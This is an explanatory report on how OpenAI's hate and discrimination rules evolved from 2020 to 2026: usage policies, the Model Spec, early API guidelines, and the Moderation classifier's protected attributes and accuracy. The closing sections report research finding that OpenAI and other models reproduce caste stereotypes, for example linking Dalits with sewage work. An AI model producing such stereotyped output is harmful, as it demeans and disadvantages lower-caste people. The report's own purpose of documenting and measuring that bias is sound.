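# How OpenAI's rules on hate and discrimination have changed since 2020

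## OpenAI's rule documents and how their past versions are known

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. In 2020 it began giving outside developers access to its language model GPT-3 through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Since then it has published rules on what people may do with its models and what the models should write, including rules on hateful and discriminatory content.

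OpenAI's rules on hate and discrimination are spread across several documents, which have different readers and different effects. OpenAI has rewritten most of them more than once, and their wording now differs considerably. The usage policies in force since 20 November 2026 do not name traits such as race or religion, and they mention hate only in connection with violence. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, prohibited hateful content in its 2025 versions and listed such traits.

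### Whom each document binds

OpenAI's usage policies are its published rules on what customers and users may do with its services. Until February 2023, the company had separate use-case policies, which covered the applications developers could build, and content policies, which covered the material people could produce. Its image generator, DALL·E, had its own content rules.

These policies bind people by contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) included the usage policies, and anyone who used the services agreed to those terms. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), a separate agreement for companies, covered the API and the business editions of ChatGPT, while individual use fell under the ordinary terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) applied to all users of its models, tools and services under either agreement, and OpenAI could suspend or close the account of anyone who broke them seriously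 or repeatedly.

Other AI developers have the same type of rules. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of such documents, says that developers list the kinds of content they forbid and reserve the power to punish users, for instance by limiting their queries or banning them. The study adds that developers often filter their training data to match the policy, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 when it reduced the amount of some erotic material. A policy written for users can therefore also shape the model a little.

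A moderation classifier is a model that labels text or images by category of harm. OpenAI offers one to developers as the Moderation endpoint, which receives text from a developer's program and returns a set of labels. Each category has a written definition that guides what the system flags but does not bind anyone. OpenAI also uses classifiers to police its own services. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), they work alongside reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Staff may then review what these systems flag. A flag alone does not establish that anyone broke a rule.

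Two further documents concern the model's answers. The reviewer guidelines, which OpenAI made public in 2023, were instructions to the people who rated sample answers during training. The Model Spec followed in May 2024. Apart from an overview meant mainly for human readers, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists of direct instructions to the model, each with an authority level that determines whether developers or users can override it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats a departure from the Spec that training has caused as a serious bug, to be fixed by changing either the behaviour or the text. The same post distinguishes between the two main documents: the Spec describes the model, and the usage policies set out how people should use it. A model's departure from the Spec does not mean that a customer has broken a contract.

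Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a leaflet that calls the members of some religion vermin. The Model Spec covers whether ChatGPT should write it, the classifier's definitions affect whether an automated system flags the exchange, and the usage policies determine whether OpenAI may act against the user's account. OpenAI can change any one of these texts without changing the others. A trait that disappears from the usage policies may therefore still be in the Model Spec, so its disappearance is not evidence that the model will now write the leaflet. OpenAI also does not keep all these texts in one place. Its *Terms & policies* index lists nearly forty documents, from advertising rules to a UK tax strategy, and includes the usage policies but not the Model Spec.

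### Protected attributes, hate and discrimination

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or religion, that a rule forbids as a basis for hate or unequal treatment. OpenAI's documents also use "class", "characteristic", "trait" and "group", with no consistent difference in meaning.

A rule can name such attributes in a closed list or an open one. A closed list protects only the attributes it names. If a policy forbids insults based on race, religion or sex and lists nothing else, it doesn't cover an insult based on caste, unless someone argues that caste is a form of race or religion. An open list gives examples and ends in "etc." or a similar phrase. It probably covers caste, but somebody has to judge whether caste is enough like the examples. Open lists therefore cover more, but their limits are harder to predict. Removals from an open list are also harder to interpret, because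 an attribute that is no longer named may still be protected.

Hateful content attacks or demeans people because of a protected attribute. Discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected attribute, for example in hiring or housing, even if no one writes anything hateful.

The leaflet is hateful, but it involves no decision about anyone's job, flat or loan. A landlord whose software ranks applicants for a flat and puts those with foreign-sounding surnames at the bottom is discriminating, but a classifier that looks for hateful language would find nothing to flag in the courteous letter sent to the rejected applicants. A ban on only hateful content or only discriminatory decisions would therefore fail to cover one of these cases.

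### The versions by date

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ends with a changelog of fourteen entries, the earliest from February 2021. The Model Spec's page has no changelog, so the dates of its versions come from other sources. The Verge covered the first version in May 2024, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced the second. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four more between September 2025 and August 2026, and the newest came with OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

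| Date | Document |
|---|---|
| 26 February 2021 | Use case guidelines |
| 12 March 2021 | Use case guidelines |
| 4 August 2021 | Use case guidelines |
| 15 November 2021 | Usage guidelines (new title) |
| 19 January 2022 | Usage guidelines |
| 9 March 2022 | Usage guidelines, recast as "App Review" |
| 7 June 2022 | Use-case policies |
| 25 October 2022 | Use-case policies |
| 9 November 2022 | Use-case policies |
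| 15 February 2023 | Usage policies |
| 10 January 2024 | Usage policies |
| 8 May 2024 | Model Spec (first version) |
| 29 January 2025 | Usage policies |
| 12 February 2025 | Model Spec |
| 12 September 2025 | Model Spec |
| 27 October 2025 | Model Spec |
| 29 October 2025 | Usage policies |
| 18 December 2025 | Model Spec |
| 18 August 2026 | Model Spec |
| 21 October 2026 | Usage policies (in force from 20 November 2026) |
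| 29 October 2026 | Model Spec |

The changelog gives no title for the rules from the second half of 2022, but its February 2023 entry refers back to them as "Use-case policies."

The dates do not all mean the same thing. The entry of 21 October 2026 announced a text that took effect a month later. The entry of 29 October 2025 almost certainly gives the day the rules took effect, some weeks after they were published. The data company Databricks keeps printouts of the policies on its documentation site, and its copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), printed on 3 October, already has the text that belongs to the 29 October entry. A second printout, made on 7 November, has the same list of sensitive areas. A gap of a few weeks matters little over six years, but it can affect whether a policy change seems to come before or after a news story.

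The list also has gaps. The oldest entry, from February 2021, records a clarification, which implies that an earlier text existed, but the changelog has nothing on the rules of 2020. OpenAI warned in February 2025 that it would not write a blog post for every Model Spec update, so a release in the spring of 2025 could be missing. The record for autumn 2026 is more secure because Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) dates the version just before the October one to 18 August.

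### Recovering the old wording

The changelog dates each change but gives little detail about it. The January 2024 entry, for instance, describes a general rewrite as clearer and more specific to each service. Of the fourteen entries, the longest, from October 2026, has four sentences, and the others have one or two. None contains the word "hate" or "discrimination". To learn which attributes a policy listed at a given time, a reader has to find the policy itself.

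OpenAI keeps some of the old texts online. The current usage policies link to the previous version, and the November 2023 business terms are available as an archived page. The Model Spec is much better documented. Its releases have their own dated web addresses, so a link to the October 2025 text still leads to that text after later releases. In February 2025 OpenAI gave up its copyright in the Spec, so anyone may lawfully keep and republish a copy. It also set up a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, and said it would regularly publish new versions there.

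Most of the evidence for past versions of the usage policies comes from outside OpenAI. Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save dated snapshots of web pages. A snapshot shows what a page contained on the day it was captured, but a change can only be dated to the period between two captures, and an edit that OpenAI made and reversed within that period leaves no trace. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services, also publishes short memos by its contributors. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) covers the rewrite of 10 January 2024. It reports that OpenAI sorted its prohibitions into three lists, and that the "universal" list included the older restrictions, rephrased and with added examples. The memo gives more detail than the changelog, but it is still a summary and can't show whether a particular attribute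 survived the rephrasing.

Other people have also copied past versions for their own purposes. A database of software licences holds the terms of use of 14 March 2023, and a personal site holds the usage policies of February 2023. Nobody guarantees that these copies are complete or exact, but some can be partly checked. The February 2023 copy, for example, is dated 15 February, which matches OpenAI's changelog. There is little reason to doubt two independent copies that agree word for word. A single copy calls for more caution, especially when it is used to show that a word was absent from the original, because someone copying carelessly is more likely to drop a word than to add one.

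### What the public texts leave out

OpenAI's changelog may omit some edits. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' terms, logged a change to one sentence of the usage policies on 25 June 2026, but the changelog has no entry between October 2025 and October 2026. The change may have been trivial, since ConductAtlas had also logged an edit in May that affected only the page's language menu. Its record begins on 11 May 2026, so it can't show how many unlisted edits were made before then.

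OpenAI also overwrites explanatory pages. Before the latest policies took effect, OpenAI's help article *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) described the coming changes. The article is now titled *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) and written in the past tense, with no note of the revision. The revision removed nothing of substance, but someone who found only the later page would not know that an earlier one had existed.

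The Model Spec also has small unlisted edits, but they matter less because the full texts survive and anyone can compare a single clause across versions. OpenAI's release notes for October and December 2025 and August 2026 all mention minor edits without itemising them. For *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes on AI, used a marked-up comparison of the October 2026 text and the previous version. He found many line edits and passages that OpenAI had moved or reworded piecemeal.

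Some of OpenAI's rules were never published, so no archive contains them. Its page on content moderation lists the detection tools and possible penalties, but not the instructions reviewers use to tell hateful messages from merely rude ones. The October 2025 Model Spec says that the public version may not include every detail, and refers to "detailed policies" as another source of instructions. In March 2026 OpenAI confirmed that the Spec does not record every internal policy distinction. The current usage policies also allow OpenAI to grant chosen partners exceptions to certain restrictions case by case, and any such private arrangements are unknown.

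A shorter public text is therefore weak evidence of looser enforcement. When OpenAI deletes a list of attributes from the usage policies, its reviewers may still apply the same list from an internal document.

The date of a Model Spec also marks only when OpenAI published its intentions for its models. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, and when the October 2026 version appeared, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported the company's statement that its current models did not yet fully reflect it. The models may have changed before or after a Spec's date, or only in part.

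## The GPT-3 API guidelines, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, which developers had to apply to join. The API's main model, GPT-3, was trained on a vast amount of internet text and would continue almost any prompt, including a racist one. OpenAI's early rules dealt mainly with who could use the model and for what kind of product, and much less with the text it could generate.

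### What OpenAI promised at launch

Two versions of the launch announcement survive. The one on OpenAI's website (2020) includes questions and answers that the company revised on 18 September 2020. A blog had copied the original version on 31 July under the title *OpenAI API* (2020). The copy is probably accurate, because ITPro's June report, *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’*, quotes the same sentences on bias.

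OpenAI originally said it would end access to the GPT-3 API for uses that caused physical or mental harm. Its examples were harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The list did not include hate, but it was open-ended, and OpenAI expected to expand and refine it. Hateful content could therefore have counted as a harm, but developers had to infer this.

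OpenAI discussed harmful bias under a separate question. It admitted that its models had biases that would "appear on occasion in generated text". It promised to write usage guidelines with its users, to develop tools for labelling biased output and intervening, and to research bias and fairness itself. It did not promise to forbid biased output, and it named no groups that bias might harm.

The September revision was blunter because it dropped the words "on occasion". By then, the usage guidelines existed. OpenAI added that bias depends partly on where and how people use a system, and said it would work with developers to make sure humans monitored their applications. It also said it would end access for applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their own users.

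Eleven days later, *Your favorite A.I. language tool is toxic* (Vanian, 2020) reported that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, had found language models prone to racist and sexist output. The researchers had tested GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, but told Fortune magazine that the findings applied to nearly every popular model. OpenAI replied that it had recently updated its answers to address bias and toxicity more specifically. The update came before the article, but the research may have contributed to it, because the revised text names the Allen Institute among the academic partners whose results OpenAI already had.

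### Approval before launch

By September 2020, OpenAI required a review of every application before it went live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how risky it was, who the end users were and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They also asked how open-ended the application was, which OpenAI called a key factor. An application that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt was especially easy to misuse. Developers could make such an application safer by limiting its topics, filtering its output, capping the length of texts or having a person check them.

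These restrictions controlled hateful content indirectly. A program that only answers questions about a company's delivery times gives users little opportunity to produce hateful content, so the reviewer doesn't need a definition of it.

The use-case guidelines described for developers which applications were likely to pass review. No full copy from this period is readily available, and their wording is known mainly from quotations. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), a handbook for developers, quotes OpenAI's definition of safety as "freedom from conditions that can cause physical, psychological, or social harm to people". The examples of harm included distress and misinformation.

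The surviving quotations show roughly how the guidelines sorted applications:

- **Almost always approvable.** *Exploring GPT-3* puts its own sample program here, because it answered questions only from a file that the developer supplied. Even then, approval was not guaranteed.
- **Sometimes approved, on conditions.** A developer's forum post, *Confused with the use case guideline*, quotes the entry on programs that summarise text. They could take at most a paragraph of input and had to use OpenAI's content filter to exclude "unsafe" output.
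- **Disallowed.** Another thread, *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, quotes a ban on applications that misled users into believing a human had written the responses.

According to the handbook's chapter *Going live*, an application counted as live once more than five people, including the developer's colleagues, received its output. Anyone who launched without approval could lose access immediately and perhaps permanently.

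Chatbots had particularly strict guidelines. In a thread titled *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one developer complained that the rules seemed arbitrary and had made a half-built product impermissible. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, quotes the company's documentation on risk. One entry, "Perpetuating discriminatory attitudes", warns that a system may persuade users to believe harmful things about groups, "e.g. by using racist, sexist, or ableist language". The entry refers to race, sex and disability as examples of a risk for developers to consider, not as part of a prohibition. Another developer in the thread had built a chatbot without the content filter and asked it whether using a certain racist word was racist, and it answered that it was not.

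### The first content filter

During the beta, an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat for its article *The promise and shortcomings of OpenAI's GPT-3* that the company was applying toxicity filters to the model, but declined to explain what they might accomplish. OpenAI later documented a free content filter for developers, a language model trained to label text as 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe.

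The English documentation, reproduced on a Japanese translator's page titled *OpenAI API ドキュメント 日本語訳*, defined the label "sensitive" as text that could be about something political or religious, or "talking about a protected class such as race or nationality". It defined "unsafe" as text containing profanity, "prejudiced or hateful language", material unsuitable for the workplace, or harmful portrayals of "certain groups/people".

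The definition of sensitive text named protected attributes, but the definition of unsafe text did not. By these definitions, a neutral sentence about Nigerian nationality would get a 1 (sensitive), and an insult to Nigerians would get a 2 (unsafe). The words "such as" show that race and nationality were examples of protected classes, not a full list. The definition of sensitive text also mentioned religion, but as a delicate subject alongside politics, not as an example of a protected class.

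OpenAI advised developers not to show users any text labelled 2, and to accept a 0 or a 1 as the filter's result. Mentioning race was not supposed to get a text blocked. Developers were to count a 2 only if the filter gave that label a probability above about 70 per cent (a log probability above −0.355). Otherwise, they were to use whichever of the other two labels was more probable. OpenAI warned that the filter still produced many false alarms. It performed worse on fiction, poetry and code, and had no knowledge of events after 2019.

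The evidence for this wording is good but not complete. A developer thread, *Content-Filter JS code*, repeats the definition of unsafe text word for word. The only source for the phrase "protected class" is the Japanese page, but the translation printed beside it has the same two examples, so a copying error is unlikely. The page dates from late 2022 or early 2023, when OpenAI was already recommending the newer Moderation endpoint instead. Earlier documentation may have been worded differently.

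### The content guidelines of November 2021

OpenAI added a "Content guidelines" section on 15 November 2021, according to its changelog. Three days later it removed the waitlist, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI had previously reviewed developers before giving them even experimental access (Axios, *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open*, 2021). After the change, developers still needed approval for production-scale applications.

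The announcement set out nine categories of content that users must not knowingly generate, or knowingly allow others to generate:

- **Hate:** "Content that expresses, incites, or promotes hate based on identity."
- **Harassment:** bullying, threats and similar abuse aimed at a particular person.
- **Violence:** praise or encouragement of violence, and delight in other people's pain or humiliation.
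- **Self-harm:** content that promotes, encourages or depicts it, including eating disorders.
- **Adult:** sexually arousing content and the promotion of sexual services, with an exception for sex education and wellness.
- **Political:** campaign material and attempts to influence the political process.
- **Spam:** unsolicited messages in bulk.
- **Deception:** false or misleading content, such as fraud and disinformation.
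- **Malware:** attempts to produce viruses and other harmful software.

The hate clause did not list the attributes it covered, even as examples. "Identity" certainly seems to include race and religion, and it can easily be read to include caste or disability. Without examples to compare them with, it is unclear whether a person's politics, profession or football club would count. The clause also covered content that expressed hate without urging anyone to act, and it made no exception for teaching or research. A history teacher who used GPT-3 to write a sample of wartime propaganda for a lesson would have had to rely on a reviewer's judgment to allow it.

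OpenAI presented the guidelines as a clarification. It wrote that its policies had "always prohibited" uses of the API that went against the principles in its Charter, a 2018 statement of aims, and that "content like hate speech remains prohibited". It did not say that an explicit ban on hate speech had always existed. Neither version of the launch announcement mentions hate speech, although the general ban on harm in both could cover it.

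OpenAI may well have prohibited hate speech from the start, in either its guidelines for customers or its terms of service. In September 2020 it told Vanian that customers had to accept guidelines on providing safe content to their users, along with unusually strict terms of service. The 2021 announcement also refers to "updating" the content guidelines, although the changelog calls the section an addition. The evidence shows only that hateful content could fall under the harm rule in 2020 and had its own clause by November 2021.

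### How application review ended

In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022, OpenAI said it had first aimed its guidelines at risks it expected, such as misleading political content and malware. It had since stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some kinds of misuse, including advertisements for dubious medical products and "roleplaying of racist fantasies", had featured less prominently in its first risk assessments.

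OpenAI had originally capped the length of texts because it feared long pieces of propaganda, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. It had begun to build classifiers for content its policy prohibited, including hate speech, and also used them to remove such material from training data.

OpenAI phased out application review over the rest of 2022. On 9 March it reorganised the guidelines under the title "App Review", and on 7 June it arranged them by category of application, each with its own requirements. From 25 October developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, provided they followed the policies. On 9 November OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods. A forum post, *We no longer require you to register your applications with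 OpenAI*, records the company's explanation that the change would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble at the start.

OpenAI also published a rule against discriminatory uses in 2022. In June, *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement with the AI companies Cohere and AI21 Labs, recommended that providers prohibit "classifying people based on protected characteristics". By the end of the year, OpenAI's own use-case policy contained the same prohibition, under misuse of personal data. Neither text listed the protected characteristics, but the rule could apply to software that sorted people by ethnicity, even if it produced no hateful text.

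### Why automatic enforcement needs definitions

A human reviewer can work with a vague rule. If a company proposes a chatbot that plays historical villains, the reviewer can ask who will use it, require a filter or reject the proposal without deciding whether an insult about someone's caste is hate "based on identity". Staff can answer that question if it comes up.

A classifier can't put a hard case aside in this way, because it returns a result for every text it receives. It learns from texts that people have labelled, and if one person labels insults about caste as hate and another does not, it learns from contradictory examples. The labellers therefore need written instructions on which groups count. In March 2022, OpenAI wrote that defining the content its filters should detect was "challenging". A loose definition of hateful language had been enough for the older content filter, but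 OpenAI had tuned that filter to be overcautious, and its staff still decided which applications could launch.

Clear wording also mattered more to developers once OpenAI stopped approving products before launch. They then had to judge from the published policies whether a product was acceptable, and might learn of a mistake only when OpenAI demanded changes or closed their account. OpenAI also admitted that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy.

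At first, OpenAI left the definitions out of the content policy. The Japanese page shows that the policy still prohibited hate "based on identity" after registration had ended. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, which covered books and other writing produced with the API, gave "hateful content" as an example of a forbidden topic but did not define it either. OpenAI put the list of attributes in the documentation for the Moderation endpoint. In that documentation, *Omni moderation information for developers* repeats the opening words of the 2021 hate clause but replaces "identity" with named attributes.

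## The moderation classifier and its list of protected attributes

OpenAI launched the Moderation endpoint on 10 August 2022, while it was still phasing out application review. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented it as a faster and more accurate way for developers to protect their products against misuse. The endpoint was free for text that passed through OpenAI's own API, but OpenAI did not support its use on other material, such as posts on a web forum.

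### Scores and flags

For each text, the endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 in every category of harm. A higher score means greater confidence that the text belongs in the category. It also returns a true-or-false flag for each category and one overall flag. The seven original categories were hate, hate/threatening, self-harm, sexual, sexual/minors, violence and violence/graphic.

In the blog post *Using OpenAI Moderation Endpoint To Dectect Not Moderation Content*, Clay (2023) submitted the sentence "I want to kill them." The endpoint flagged it for violence, with a score of 0.89, but not for hate, with a score of 0.18. The sentence is a threat, but nothing in it connects "them" with race, religion or any other protected attribute.

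The endpoint's overall flag originally marked text that violated OpenAI's usage policies, according to a copy of the early documentation on a Chinese website, dao-ai's *适度*. The copy also warns developers not to read the scores as probabilities, so Clay's 0.18 did not mean an 18 per cent chance of hate. OpenAI's current guide describes flagged text only as "potentially harmful" and tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. Developers now use the endpoint mainly to enforce their own rules.

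### The eight attributes

The original definition of hate survives in the description that OpenAI published with its test data, OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022). OpenAI last changed this description on 9 August 2022, the day before the launch. It defines hate as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate based on" one of eight attributes:

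- race
- gender
- ethnicity
- religion
- nationality
- sexual orientation
- disability status
- caste

The early documentation that dao-ai copied lists the same eight attributes in the same order. The more severe category, hate/threatening, covered hateful content that also included violence or serious harm towards the targeted group.

The list of protected attributes is closed. A post calling all pensioners parasites attacks people for their age, which is not on the list, so it is not hate under the definition. The 2021 content guidelines prohibited hate "based on identity", which made it easier to argue that such a post was hate.

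Caste is the least expected of the eight. It is a hereditary system of social rank from the Indian subcontinent that traditionally places Brahmins at the top and Dalits, once called untouchables, at the bottom. The documentation for OpenAI's older content filter did not mention caste, and OpenAI did not explain in the launch post why it added it.

The technical paper behind the endpoint, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), defines hateful content more loosely, as abuse of "specific chosen groups", or of their members, because of their group identities. It does not list the groups. Some of the training examples also fit the published list imperfectly. For example, a sentence calling all immigrants repulsive is labelled "hate", but immigration status is not among the eight attributes, although nationality comes close.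 Because a classifier learns from its examples rather than from the documentation, it may well react to hatred of groups outside the list, even though the published list is closed.

### How OpenAI trained the classifier

Markov and colleagues divided statements about groups into four types:

- **H2:** threats against a group or calls for violence. The paper treats these as undesired.
- **H1:** derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements. These are also undesired.
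- **H0.a:** neutral statements that refer to a group identity, which are acceptable.
- **H0.b:** hate speech in context, such as a quotation that the writer comments on. This is acceptable too.

"Dalits are dirty" would be labelled H1, and "my neighbour is a Dalit" would be labelled H0.a. A newspaper report that quotes the insult to condemn it would be labelled H0.b. The 2021 content guidelines had no such allowance for quotation.

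The classifier began as a GPT model. The researchers replaced its final layer with eight separate outputs, including one for hateful content in general and another for H2 alone. They trained it on labelled text from public datasets, web pages and OpenAI's customer traffic, and on synthetic examples.

In one experiment, labellers found hateful text in only 0.17 per cent of randomly chosen samples of the traffic. The researchers therefore used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps to choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large random batch of traffic, and the researchers picked some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Hateful content made up 3.09 per cent of the texts they chose this way, about 18 times the share in the random samples.

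To keep the labels consistent, the researchers held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the labellers' instructions with clearer definitions and more examples. Auditors rechecked small samples in each category. To find remaining mistakes, the researchers split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. Where a model's prediction differed from the label, they marked the text as suspect. They audited some of the suspect texts and relabelled all the suspect texts if more than 30 per cent of those audited were mislabelled.

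The classifier had learned to associate certain groups with hate because people often mention them in hateful text. Earlier versions gave the phrase "black women." a high hate score, although it insults nobody. The researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group or an object, such as a black blanket. They labeled the sentences about groups hateful and the sentences about objects safe. The classifier could learn from these pairs that neither an insult nor a group's name was hateful on its own. The method reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

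### Accuracy on hate in 2022 and 2024

Markov and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. A lower threshold for flagging usually raises recall and reduces precision. The AUPRC summarises precision and recall across all thresholds in one number, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

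The paper compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective API, a tool from the Google unit Jigsaw that rates online comments:

| Test set | OpenAI, 2022 | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public test set, hate | 0.797 | 0.691 |
| Jigsaw comments, identity hate | 0.689 | 0.664 |
| TweetEval, hate | 0.647 | 0.596 |
| Stormfront forum, hate | 0.905 | 0.875 |

OpenAI's classifier did better on all four test sets. The widest gap was on the set that OpenAI's labellers had marked using OpenAI's own categories, which favoured its classifier. The other gaps were modest, and the TweetEval score shows that short posts from Twitter remained difficult.

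Another experiment suggests that the classifier's scores depended on how closely its training data resembled the text it had to classify. On real customer traffic, a version trained only on public data scored 0.417 on hate. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.551, and then adding 60,000 labelled samples of customer traffic raised it to 0.843.

Markov and colleagues acknowledge that much of their data came from an American context and that they designed the categories to fit it, which is a reason for caution about caste. Only about 5 per cent of the training samples were in languages other than English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested the classifier on them.

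OpenAI has replaced its 2022 classifier, but the hate score has barely changed. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the model released in September 2024 a score of 0.790 on hate, against 0.797 for its 2022 predecessor. The harassment score rose from 0.619 to 0.832. The document refers to the public 2022 test set but also reports scores for categories that did not exist then, so OpenAI must have extended or relabelled the data. The two sets of figures are therefore only roughly comparable.

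### The line between hate and harassment

The classifier's taxonomy included harassment from the start. The 2022 definition covered content that "may be used to torment or annoy individuals in real life", or that made harassment more likely. But Markov and colleagues explain in a footnote that OpenAI was still improving this category and would make it available later. For roughly its first year, the endpoint therefore had no category for insults to an individual, such as a classmate, although it could report insults to a religion.

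By June 2023 OpenAI had made this limit explicit. In the documentation that Clay copied, the definition of hate has an added note that hateful content aimed at non-protected groups, such as chess players, "is not covered by this category". The documentation still lists only seven categories, and none of them is harassment.

OpenAI added the new category within the next four months. A sample of the endpoint's output that the developer luizmarcus (2023) saved on 21 October includes both harassment and harassment/threatening. OpenAI could then classify attacks on chess players, which its note now lists as harassment. It probably changed the note's wording at the same time, but the new wording is confirmed only in its document of June 2026.

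The current definition of harassment covers harassing language "towards any target". It no longer mentions individuals, so it can apply to a whole group, including a protected one. Hate still requires one of the eight attributes, and OpenAI has not changed the list since 2022. The only change is that the definition of hate/threatening now repeats the list in full.

The three invented sentences below show the effect of these edits. Their labels follow from the wording of the definitions, and the classifier might score the sentences differently.

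| Sentence | August 2022 | Current definitions |
|---|---|---|
| "Dalits are dirty and should stay out of our temple." | Hate | Hate, and arguably harassment |
| "Chess players are disgusting." | No category | Harassment |
| "Someone should beat up every pensioner." | Violence | Harassment/threatening, and perhaps violence |

The insult to Dalits counted as hate in 2022 and still does. The insult to chess players was not flagged in 2022 but is now. The threat against pensioners would be flagged under either version, but in 2022 only as violence, a label that did not show that the writer had singled out a group.

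These differences matter only to some developers. A developer who blocks everything with an overall flag will now treat the insults to Dalits and to chess players alike. One who suspends accounts for hate but only hides harassing posts will treat them differently, so which users lose their accounts will depend on the list of eight attributes.

OpenAI built the September 2024 model on GPT-4o, and it accepts images as well as text. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it checks images only for the violence, self-harm and sexual categories, but not sexual/minors. The current guide still lists hate and harassment as text-only, so a racist cartoon submitted without accompanying text gets a hate score of 0.

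OpenAI also tested the 2024 model in 40 languages and found it more accurate than the previous model in 98 per cent of them. The largest gains, measured for harmful content overall and not for hate alone, were in Telugu (6.4 times the earlier score), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). All three are languages of South Asia, where much abuse about caste presumably appears. Gains of that size imply that the old model had detected very little in these languages. So although the endpoint's definition of hate named caste, for its first two years it was probably of little use against casteist abuse in those languages.

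### Caste bias in OpenAI's models

Research on caste has mostly examined what language models write rather than what moderation classifiers detect. A common method compares sentences that differ in a single word. *Indian-BhED* (2023), a dataset for measuring India-specific bias, pairs stereotypical sentences with versions that reverse the stereotype. Its caste sentences test whether a model associates Brahmins with being pure, scholarly or honest, and Dalits with being dirty, uneducated or criminal. MIT Technology Review used the dataset to investigate caste bias in OpenAI's models in 2025.

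The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes similar results for ChatGPT-5. When researchers asked it to complete the sentence "The sewage cleaner is", it often answered "Dalit". When they asked who was clever, it overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin". The article doesn't name these researchers or give percentages, and its own audit covered models from other companies.

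Academic studies have looked for the same bias in older OpenAI models. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing bias, reports that GPT-4o favoured higher-ranked castes such as Brahmins and Kayasthas over Dalits. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, by Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, audits GPT-4 Turbo for bias about caste and religion. It argues that earlier work concentrated on race, gender and other identities prominent in the Global North, and mostly judged models by single responses. *DECASTE*, by Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, sets out to measure caste stereotypes along several dimensions.

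The evidence that OpenAI's models have reproduced caste stereotypes is fairly strong, because different research groups found them in different models. There is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary use. Fill-in-the-blank tests force a model to choose a group even when the sentence gives no basis for choosing, and people seldom ask ChatGPT to name the caste of someone in a particular job, such as a sewage cleaner.

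### What naming caste can achieve

The word "identity" had left unclear whether casteist abuse should count as hate, and naming caste in the definition makes clear that it should. A developer in Mumbai can therefore report an error if the endpoint misses an obvious case. If caste were not on the list, an insult to Dalits would not count as hate under the current definitions, just as an insult to chess players does not, unless it also fell under another attribute.

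The definition does little about stereotypes, because the classifier judges one text at a time. "The sewage cleaner is Dalit" could be a plain statement of fact about one person, which the 2022 taxonomy would accept as neutral. The bias appears only when a model gives the same answer repeatedly, and it can appear without any mention of caste. In its audit, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate asked xAI's model Grok to name a person doing manual scavenging, the illegal but persistent practice of clearing human waste by hand. Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki". Valmiki is a surname historically tied to communities that others forced into this work. The answer is only a name, so it contains no hateful language for a filter to detect.

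The center therefore argues that companies should address caste during training and evaluation rather than rely on moderation afterwards. It recommends tests that change only a person's surname and compare the results. In its own comparison, Google's Gemini described a fictional entrepreneur called Kamble, a Dalit-coded name, as the founder of a sustainable packaging company that created opportunities for marginalised women. It described one called Sharma as the founder of a venture-backed health-technology company. Both portraits are flattering, and the bias lies in the difference between them. The audit reports individual examples rather than rates, so it doesn't show how common the bias is. Still, the argument against relying on moderation applies to any classifier that sees each portrait separately, because it can't compare them.

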